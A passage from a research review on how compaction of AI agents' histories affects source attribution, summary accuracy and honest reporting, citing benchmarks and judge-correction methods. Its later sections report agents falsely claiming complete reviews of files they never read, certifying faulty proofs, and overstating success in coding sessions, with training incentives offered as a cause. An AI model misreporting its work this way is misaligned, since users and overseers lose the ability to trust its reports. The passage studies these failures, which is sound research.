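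Which model writes the summary also matters, and a newer model isn't always better. When Zhu and colleagues had models repeatedly summarise a memory, 60 percent of the test facts were lost by the end with Claude Haiku 5.5, but only 22 percent with the older Haiku 4.5. Chen and colleagues compared twelve models as summarisers, and task success ranged from 46.0 to 68.5 percent, but each model wrote only one summary per task, so some of this range is chance.

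All these figures concern facts or completed tasks. They make it likely that compressors cause most source errors too, but a source may be easier to drop than a fact because the sentence still makes sense without the source.

### Citations after compaction

*REMORY* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing sources. Its system adds as many as 4,096 memory tokens to a summary. Each token is a list of numbers rather than a word, and a separate network has learned to produce these tokens so that the agent continues as it would have with the full history.

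They tested it on SummHay, in which a model answers questions about a large collection of documents and cites the documents that support each point. The test used Qwen3.8-27B and covered 92 questions on ten collections. Coverage is how much of the expected content the answer contains. Citation F1 combines the share of citations that are correct with the share of correct documents that the model cites. The joint score combines coverage with citations.

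| What the model had | Coverage | Citation F1 | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 72.5 | 56.6 | 43.4 |
| Summary | 67.6 | 57.0 | 39.8 |
| Summary with more text | 67.5 | 56.9 | 39.8 |
| Summary with memory tokens | 68.0 | 61.0 | 43.4 |

Summarising lowered coverage by about 5 points but left citation F1 almost unchanged. This is consistent with weaker item memory and intact source memory, but the summary may also have dropped the points that were hardest to cite, since the citation score counts only points that the answer covers. The ACSIM described earlier can likewise change when a different set of events survives.

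The memory tokens raised citation F1 by 4 points, while the same amount of extra text had no effect. The gain was just as large for the 553 points that the model covered both with and without the tokens, so it isn't due to different points surviving. The 95 percent interval for the gain in joint score is 0.7 to 6.2 points, so the benefit could be small.

In SummHay, as in MemDerive, every document comes from outside the model, so a correct citation doesn't show that the model can identify the kind of event it is citing. An agent could correctly cite step 40 for a deployment but report the deployment as completed when it had only planned it at that step. Another agent might correctly report that the user mentioned the backup but be unable to identify the message. A complete test would score both the step and the kind of event.

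Memory tokens also make it harder to find the cause of an error. Only the model they were trained for can use them, so a different model can't serve as the independent reader. The tokens are lists of numbers, so the tester can't label their entries.

### Unsupported entries in OpenClaw's summaries

Min and Chen examined the summaries themselves. They first collected 29 compaction prompts from agent developers' official repositories and documentation, which excluded Claude Code and other products with unpublished prompts. Of these, 18 ask for decisions and 17 for remaining work, and 21 ask for at least one of the two. To follow such a prompt, a compressor has to work out where the task stands and what should happen next, and it writes its conclusions into the same text as the record of events.

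They then had GPT-5.6 Luna attempt 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, three times each. The same model wrote the summaries using OpenClaw's prompt. A judge model called Jev classified an entry as supported if it contained information from a tool output or from the previous summary. The runs produced 667 summaries with 26,881 entries:

| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
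|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-do items | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

The last two sections contain 15 percent of the entries but about three fifths of the unsupported ones. Min and Chen group decisions and to-do items as "reasoning entries". Of these, 38.7 percent were unsupported overall, and 54.9 percent were unsupported in first summaries.

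**Compressors kept writing new unsupported entries.** Only 20.5 percent of the unsupported reasoning entries reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3 percent were still there three summaries later. Yet the average number per summary hardly changed, from 4.3 in first summaries to 3.9 in second and 3.8 in later ones. Deleting such entries once would therefore not be enough. Some of the apparently new entries may be old ones reworded, because Min and Chen counted an entry as the same only if at least about 90 percent of its characters matched, and OpenClaw prompts the compressor to condense the old summary again.

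**In most failed runs, the agent caused the failure by following a summary entry.** Of the 270 runs, 44 failed. Min and Chen excluded nine because the task's official solution was inconsistent with its data. In 29 of the other 35, the agent caused the failure by following a specific summary entry. Tool outputs supported four of these entries, contradicted three, and gave no support for the other 22.

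In 15 runs, the summary changed the meaning of the user's instructions, as with the film titles. In five others, it included an instruction to deliver something nobody had asked for. One of these tasks was to refund a payment, and the compressor added a to-do item to report the resulting transaction. The agent submitted the transaction number as its answer when it should have submitted no answer. Three summaries contradicted a tool output, for example by recording the wrong total for payments to a roommate. The last six carried forward an earlier choice by the agent or presented a partial result as complete.

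In most of these runs the agent read its summary correctly and followed it. An independent reader would probably have drawn the same conclusion from the text, so the error would count as the compressor's.

The figure of 29 out of 35 doesn't show that unsupported entries cause failures, because after compaction agents probably carry out summary entries in successful runs too, and Min and Chen don't report how often. The failures also aren't independent, since nine of them come from one group of similar tasks. Counting similar failures on similar tasks only once leaves 19 failures, of which 15 followed an entry.

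### Why "supported" is not a source label

The two-way test groups several of the four sources together. These invented entries show how it would treat them:

| Entry and situation | Correct label | Two-way result |
|---|---|---|
| "Exported the report to q3.csv", after a successful export | Performed | Supported |
| "The invoice is due on 3 May", from a tool output | Reported, by a tool | Supported |
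| "The user wants a CSV file", from the task instruction | Reported, by the user | Unsupported |
| "A slow query causes the timeouts", a conclusion of the agent | Inferred | Unsupported |
| "Send the report to the accountant", an intention of the agent | Planned | Unsupported |
| "Sent the report", when nobody had | None | Unsupported |

An accurately recorded plan and an invented action get the same result, although only the invented action is an error.

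The test can also miss a real source error. Suppose a tool lists a file called backup.sql that the user made, and the summary credits the agent with making it. The file name came from a tool output, so the judge would probably call the entry supported. Summaries can therefore have a low share of unsupported entries and still often confuse the agent's actions with other people's.

### Deleting the unsupported entries

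Min and Chen next deleted every entry that Jev called unsupported before the agent saw the summary. They used 168 other AppWorld tasks and 95 OfficeBench tasks, which involve documents, spreadsheets and email. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three of its runs:

| Benchmark and model | No compaction | Full summary | Unsupported entries deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
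| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

The AppWorld gains correspond to 15 and 12 more tasks, but the OfficeBench gains correspond to only five and two. Average success across runs changed less. It rose by 5.3, 3.2 and 1.1 points in the first three settings and fell by 1.0 in the last.

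The improvement evidently depends on which entries the judge deletes, not just on how short the summary is. When the compressor's own model replaced Jev as the judge, it deleted a similar share of entries, but in three of the four settings the agent solved fewer tasks in all three runs than it did with the full summary.

In one task, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log records each habit as yes or no, so the agent should have changed meditation to no. Instead, the compressor added an entry to the summary recording a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the meditation line in two of three runs. The agent succeeded in the third run despite the same summary entry, and it succeeded every time when that entry was removed, so the entry made the mistake more likely but not certain.

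This explanation doesn't account for all the gains. On each of ten AppWorld tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna failed at least twice with full summaries and never with shortened ones. Min and Chen could trace the failures to an unsupported entry in only four of those tasks.

Deletion can also remove useful information. In another task, the compressor correctly noted that a message should go only to newly registered recipients, but the note was deleted after Jev labeled it unsupported. GPT-5.6 Luna found the restriction again in the task instruction, but MiniMax-M3 missed it and failed twice. A source label would have kept the restriction and shown the agent that it should check the instruction.

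Both benchmarks give the agent a single instruction, which stays in its context after compaction. In a longer conversation, deleting "the user wants CSV files" could remove the only record of the request. Min and Chen acknowledge they haven't tested this case. They also used only one compressor prompt. They triggered compaction at 4,096 tokens on AppWorld and 2,048 on OfficeBench, far below the usual thresholds.

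Some developers use a label instead of deletion. According to Min and Chen, the agent Hermes introduces every summary with a notice telling the model to treat the summary as background, not as instructions. But the notice applies equally to measured results and guesses, so it doesn't help the agent tell them apart.

### How reliable the judge is

Agents in the four-condition comparison choose from fixed answers, so a tester can score them without a judge. But labelling tens of thousands of entries requires a judge, and the judge's errors become part of the result.

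Min and Chen compared Jev with the annotators' labels for 300 reasoning entries. Jev ranked the entries well, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.905. GPT-5.6 Luna reached 0.792.

A good ranking doesn't guarantee good decisions at a particular threshold. The published percentages imply these counts at the threshold Min and Chen used:

| Annotators' label | Jev: supported | Jev: unsupported |
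|---|---|---|
| Supported | 158 | 88 |
| Unsupported | 5 | 49 |

Jev labelled 137 entries unsupported, while the annotators labelled 54 unsupported, including 49 of Jev's 137. Jev and the annotators agreed on 69 percent of all entries, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.34, compared with 0.95 between the two rounds of annotation. In signal detection terms, Jev discriminates well but has a strong bias towards "unsupported". It receives only the passages that a keyword search retrieves, so it may have missed evidence elsewhere in the history.

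Jev is more consistent than it is accurate. Min and Chen submitted the same 1,598 entries to Jev five times, and its decision changed on 2.1 percent of them, compared with 8.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Repeating the judgement and taking a majority vote would correct few of Jev's errors, because it makes most of them every time.

### Correcting the observed share

If the judge's error rates are known, a tester can estimate the true share. The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, is

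true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the proportion of unsupported entries that the judge calls unsupported, here 49 out of 54, or 0.907. Specificity is the proportion of supported entries that it calls supported, here 158 out of 246, or 0.642. For the 38.7 percent of reasoning entries that Jev called unsupported, the correction gives

(0.387 + 0.642 − 1) / (0.907 + 0.642 − 1) = 0.029 / 0.549 = 0.053

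The corrected share is only about 5 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates, which here runs from 0 to about 16 percent. Nearly all of the width comes from the 300 annotated entries, so having Jev judge more summaries wouldn't make the estimate much more precise.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the annotated sample and in the full data. For decisions alone, the correction gives a negative share of unsupported decisions, which is impossible. Jev labeled only 21 percent of decisions unsupported, so it can't have wrongly rejected 36 percent of the supported ones. Most of the items it wrongly rejected must have been to-do items.

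The annotators found that 18 percent of their sample was unsupported. The sample was split evenly between decisions and to-do items, but 62 percent of all reasoning entries are decisions. Reweighting for this difference gives a true share of roughly 14 to 20 percent, depending on how the 54 unsupported entries divide between the two sections. That is about half of what Jev reported and about three times the corrected figure. The estimate is still approximate because the sample also overrepresented failed runs.

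A tester should therefore annotate a separate sample for each section of the summary. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that comparisons between models or conditions also need separate samples. The formula's denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When a judge graded two models' answers to biology questions, J was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the better model below the worse one on these questions, with high apparent confidence.

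The same could happen when comparing labelled and unlabelled summaries. A judge will probably make fewer mistakes when an entry states its source, so using one set of error rates for both could create a difference or hide one.

Two recent papers handle this uncertainty in ways that agent testers could copy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples whole papers and the judge's error rates together to calculate confidence intervals. It also states that one group of comparisons relies on error rates measured on another group. *ScopeBench* (2026), whose judge reports too many rule violations by agents, presents the uncorrected rate as its main result and the corrected one as a check on how much the judge's errors matter.

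With four source labels, the tester replaces sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often the judge gives each label to entries from each source. Lee and colleagues write the correction in matrix form, multiplying the observed shares by the inverse of this table. The table has twelve independent error rates, compared with two when there are only two labels, and the tester needs enough annotated entries from each source to estimate them. Planned actions that a summary records as performed may be rare in ordinary traces, so a random sample could contain too few to estimate how often the judge misses them.

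## Whether agents act and report in line with the source

An agent that can correctly identify a source when asked directly in a source probe may still ignore that source when it chooses its next step in ordinary work, where nobody asks. For example, it might be able to state that the user told it about the backup, yet change the live database without looking for the backup file.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, measured this gap with a game. In each round, one of two options earns a point, and a scorekeeper reports the result. After round four, the scorekeeper may start reporting the opposite of every result, and one independently verified result in the prompt shows whether it has. In separate prompts with the same history, the models answered whether the scorekeeper was accurate and which of two new options, C or D, earned the point. If a lying scorekeeper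 reports that C earned it, the right answer is D.

The models nearly always recognised a lying scorekeeper. But even in the histories where they recognised one, two Qwen2.5 models picked the right option only 12 to 20 percent of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B 37 to 44 percent. The rest of the time, they relied on what the scorekeeper said. They got the same question right about 99 percent of the time when the prompt stated outright what had happened, so they understood the task. These are old models that had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so a current agent that reasons first may do better.

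### A score from paired histories

To measure whether an agent uses a source, a tester can build two histories that differ only in the source of one event and compare what the agent does next. The tester decides beforehand which source calls for a check. The paired-history score is then

score = P(check | the source calls for a check) − P(check | it does not)

An agent that checks exactly when it should scores 1. Agents that check everything and agents that check nothing both score 0, so the tester should report both probabilities as well as their difference.

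Suppose in the running example the user has asked the agent to deploy once the tests pass with the new time-zone setting. In one history, the agent changes the setting, reruns the tests and sees them pass. In the other, it changes the setting and says it will rerun the tests, but compaction begins before it does. The tester then sends both agents the message "Please go ahead." The agent that reran the tests should deploy, and the agent that only planned to rerun them should do so first. The tester counts a test run at any point before deployment, even if it isn't the agent's first action, because an agent may start by listing a directory or opening a file.

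The files must be identical in both histories, or the agent could be responding to them and not to its memory. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) adds that each history must also be able to produce those files. A test run meets both conditions if the tester deletes the run's logs. A deployment changes the live service and so doesn't meet them, which means the tester would have to start two separate runs from a point before the deployment.

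The backup also makes a suitable pair of test cases. The agent either makes the backup and confirms that the file exists, or hears about the backup from the user. The same file is on disk in both cases, and the tester records whether the agent checks for it before changing the database. For an inference, the tester could record whether the agent keeps looking for evidence or stops early, as in the cases of premature commitment that Chen and colleagues described.

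These invented results for the test-run pair show how the score distinguishes stating a source from using it. The last column scores the probe answers on the same scale, as the share of agents that answer "planned" when the run was only planned minus the share that answer "planned" when it had taken place.

| What the agent had | Tests first, run only planned | Tests first, run already done | Paired-history score | Stated-source score |
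|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 92% | 12% | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Summary | 38% | 30% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Labelled summary | 64% | 14% | 0.50 | 0.90 |

With the plain summary, both scores are low, probably because the compressor wrote "tests pass" in both cases. Labels restore most of the agent's ability to name the source but much less of the behaviour that should follow from it. A tester who used only probes would conclude that labels had nearly solved the problem.

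Researchers have already run large-scale paired continuations, but they compared a summary with the fuller context rather than one source with another. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) analysed the resulting 590 compactions in *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* For each compaction, an agent continued three to five times from the fuller context and the same number of times from the summary. In 344 cases, the summary led to more failed or repeated calls among the next three actions.

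In one case, the agent had been reading payment requests in a payment app. All five continuations from the summary repeated an earlier call within their first three actions, while none of the five from the full context did. Repeated calls alone don't establish a source error, though, because the summary may have dropped the earlier call's result.

Such comparisons are also noisy. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp split the continuations at each compaction into two halves, the effects in the two halves correlated at only 0.40, so a tester needs many pairs. Mismatches between the rebuilt environments could account for some of the noise, but nobody measured whether the environments matched.

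### Decisions that followed the wording

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, came close to a paired-history test by varying how a stored fact was worded. A model controlled access to files and had a memory that a user called Alice was an administrator. In reality she was only allowed to view files. The table shows how often five models granted her access she should not have had, out of 72 requests per wording:

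| Stored wording | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, citing "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, citing the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Rumor has it | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
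| A user thinks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Any model that fully accepts the claim scores 81 percent because of the mix of requests, so the identical entries are not independent measurements.

An official record is better evidence of someone's clearance than a user's remark, so an agent that took the source into account should have granted fewer requests based on the remark. Haiku granted 34 percentage points fewer and GPT-4o mini 2 points fewer, while the other three made no distinction. Replacing "states" with "thinks" kept the user as the source but reduced unauthorised access to zero in all five models. Kwon concludes that the models responded to how confident the wording was and hardly at all to who supplied the information. In a second task, which involved approving expenses against a stored budget, naming a source made no difference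 to any of the models.

The word "reportedly" is a particular problem for compaction because a compressor would naturally use it to mark a reported event. Four of the five models treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like "Alice is an admin", and Llama treated the two nearly the same. Of the 19 Sonnet explanations that Kwon examined, 18 included a caveat that the claim was unverified or otherwise uncertain, but Sonnet granted access anyway. The explanations from GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned this uncertainty. Newer models may be more careful. Across three hearsay wordings, GPT-5.4 gave unauthorised access in only 5 percent of cases, although the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still did in 41 percent.

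A memory stated as fact can become wrong even if nobody said anything false. Kwon wrote conversations in which someone mentions early on that Alice has become an administrator, a role she later loses. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, then turned the conversations into stored facts. When the conversation mentioned that she had lost the role, both products recorded it, and Sonnet wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When she lost the role outside the conversation, both products kept the promotion as a plain fact, and Sonnet wrongly granted 11 requests with mem0 and 12 with LangMem. A memory such as "someone mentioned last week that Alice was promoted" would at least have given the agent a reason to look for newer information.

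Kwon also added an "unverified" tag to the stored value, noting that it came from an earlier record and that nobody had verified it. In the access task, the tag reduced wrong decisions from 77 to 18 percent for Sonnet and to 33 percent for Haiku, but it had almost no effect on Llama and none on GPT-4o mini or Qwen. The drawback was that, even when the memory was correct, Haiku referred 74 percent of requests to a person instead of deciding, and Sonnet referred 42 percent.

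Kwon's explanation is that a model can more easily ignore a note beside a confident sentence than doubt expressed in the sentence itself. If that is right, a bracketed label such as "tests pass [planned]" may affect an agent's behaviour less than "the tests still need to be rerun", even if the agent answers a probe the same way with either wording. A tester can compare the two wordings directly.

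Telling the models to distrust the memory prevented wrong decisions only because they referred every request to a person, including those they could have settled correctly. With an authoritative staff directory to consult, the three models Kwon tested made no wrong decisions and referred no requests. However, the directory was always right, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the directory is outdated too.

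All of these scenarios are small and artificial. The models ran at temperature 0, and the percentages describe a fixed set of constructed requests. These results can show that wording outweighed source in these cases, but not how often this happens in real use.

### When ignoring the source is reasonable

An agent that treats two sources alike isn't necessarily making a mistake. If the user states which file format they want, the user is the authority, and checking would be pointless. A company might also decide that its agents should act on stored clearances, in which case Kwon's models followed the policy. More generally, a check is worthwhile when

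probability that the claim is wrong × cost of acting on it > cost of the check

If looking for the file takes six seconds and a wrong assumption about the backup would waste ten hours of work, checking saves time on average whenever the claim has more than a 1 in 6,000 chance of being wrong. The agent can reasonably rely on its memory for a harmless detail. A paired-history test should therefore use events where the right action is indisputable.

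*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) found that agents choose poorly when they can check only some claims. Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each inherited six one-line memories and could look up the records behind two of them. One memory warned against repeating a discount that had lost customers, and the models looked up its record in about one run in five. When a newer record had withdrawn the warning, 77.3 percent of decisions still followed the outdated memory.

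When the experimenter used one of the two lookups on that record, decisions in line with the newer record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. When the warning was still valid, the same lookup changed almost nothing. Relying on the memory was therefore harmless when it was true, but the models had no information showing whether it was true when they chose what to check. With four lookups instead of two, they chose the right record in 88.7 percent of runs.

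Agents that know what a claim depends on can check more selectively. In the main experiment of *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), agents that stored the reasons for each conclusion were nearly as safe as agents that checked everything, and they made 37 percent fewer checks.

### False reports with the evidence within reach

An agent's final report to the user should also respect the source by claiming only the work the agent performed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this with OverclaimBench. Twelve models reviewed collections of 100 to 519 files, such as a billing service's code or a set of mathematical proofs, and had to report how they had covered the material. The researchers compared each report with the log, counting a file as read if the agent or a subagent had seen even one line found only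 in that file.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 19.6% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 27.5% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs, and they misled the user in 80.4 percent of those runs. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had read something from every file.

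**Memory loss can't explain most of this.** All the files for each task fit in the context window of every proprietary model. The largest collection filled 76 percent of the smallest window, though an agent's reasoning and repeated reading also take up space. Smyth and colleagues couldn't rule out context limits for the four open-weight models. The billing service is a clearer case because its files total only about 17,000 tokens. Claude Fable 5, which has a window of more than 900,000 tokens, opened 41 of the 100 files but reported that it had read the full source.

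Some agents also misreported files they had opened. In the proof review, they restated a faulty step in its usual, correct form and then certified that every step was justified. They reported what such a proof normally contains as if they had read it, much as people in the supermarket experiment remembered a cause they had only inferred.

Reports, like probes, need an uncompacted baseline, which comes from copies of the agent that still have the full trace. Without it, a tester would blame compaction for every reporting error, including those the agent would have made anyway. If 30 of 100 uncompacted copies and 45 of 100 compacted ones falsely claim a complete review, compaction has raised the rate of false claims by 15 percentage points. Compaction could also lower the rate, because a summary that records "41 of 100 files read" might lead the agent to report more honestly.

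### Incentives and memory

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is the cause. If graders see a model's report but not the work behind it, a convincing false claim to have finished earns the same reward as finishing and takes less work. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model and began rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews.

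This is a good reason not to treat every false report as a memory error. The comparison is still useful, because an incentive that is equally strong before and after compaction cancels out in the difference. But the incentive may not stay equally strong. A summary is also a report on the agent's work, and a compressor trained on the same rewards may describe unfinished work as done. An agent that reads such a summary can then make a false report in good faith.

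In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) define the problem as a mismatch between the report and the record, without judging intent. When a monitor detected a high risk of a false completion report, they prompted the agent to review its own history. This reduced such reports by an average of 40.6 percent across three small open models. The result fits a memory explanation, since the review brings neglected evidence back to the agent's attention. It fits an incentive explanation equally well, since the prompt also signals that unsupported claims are unwelcome.

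Asking separate questions about individual files would better distinguish an incentive to appear finished from a loss of source information. If a copy of the agent correctly answers that it never opened a file, but its report claims a complete review, the agent had access to the correct information but didn't use it in the report. The types of error would also help distinguish the two explanations. An incentive to appear finished should bias answers towards "performed", whereas a loss of source information should also make agents repeat finished work or credit their own actions to someone else.

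### Reports from real coding sessions

Results from constructed tasks may exaggerate the problem, and OverclaimBench's designers deliberately made their file collections demanding. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead uses real sessions that developers had agreed to share. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one claim that the session's records contradicted or didn't support. One author labelled the reports and another verified the labels, so the two judgements were not independent.

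To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, the researchers separately analysed 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported:

| Kind of error | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% |
| Misreported actions | 3.8% |
| Information credited to the wrong source | 0.9% |

The category in the last row is much narrower than source attribution as the four labels define it, so the row doesn't show that source errors hardly matter. In one session, an agent tested a plugin on its own with a simulated client and then assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. Yang and colleagues count this as overstated success. Under the four labels, the agent performed the test but inferred the normal start, and its report didn't distinguish the two.

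The sample also favours errors that users notice. A plugin that hangs is obvious, but a user may never find out that an agent took credit for a backup it hadn't made. The study confirms that false reports are common in practice, but it doesn't show that summaries cause them, because it doesn't compare sessions with and without compaction.

Yang and colleagues propose a test of scoring methods that would also suit compacted agents. It keeps the record of the work fixed and checks whether a scoring method can distinguish an accurate report from an overstated one and an overcautious one. In the running example, the accurate report would be "I changed the time-zone setting but haven't rerun the tests." An overstated report would be "The bug is fixed and the tests pass." An overcautious one would be "I may have changed some settings, but nothing is confirmed." This last report makes no false claim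 of success, but it fails to confirm an edit the agent made. A score that penalised only false claims would rate it as highly as the accurate report.
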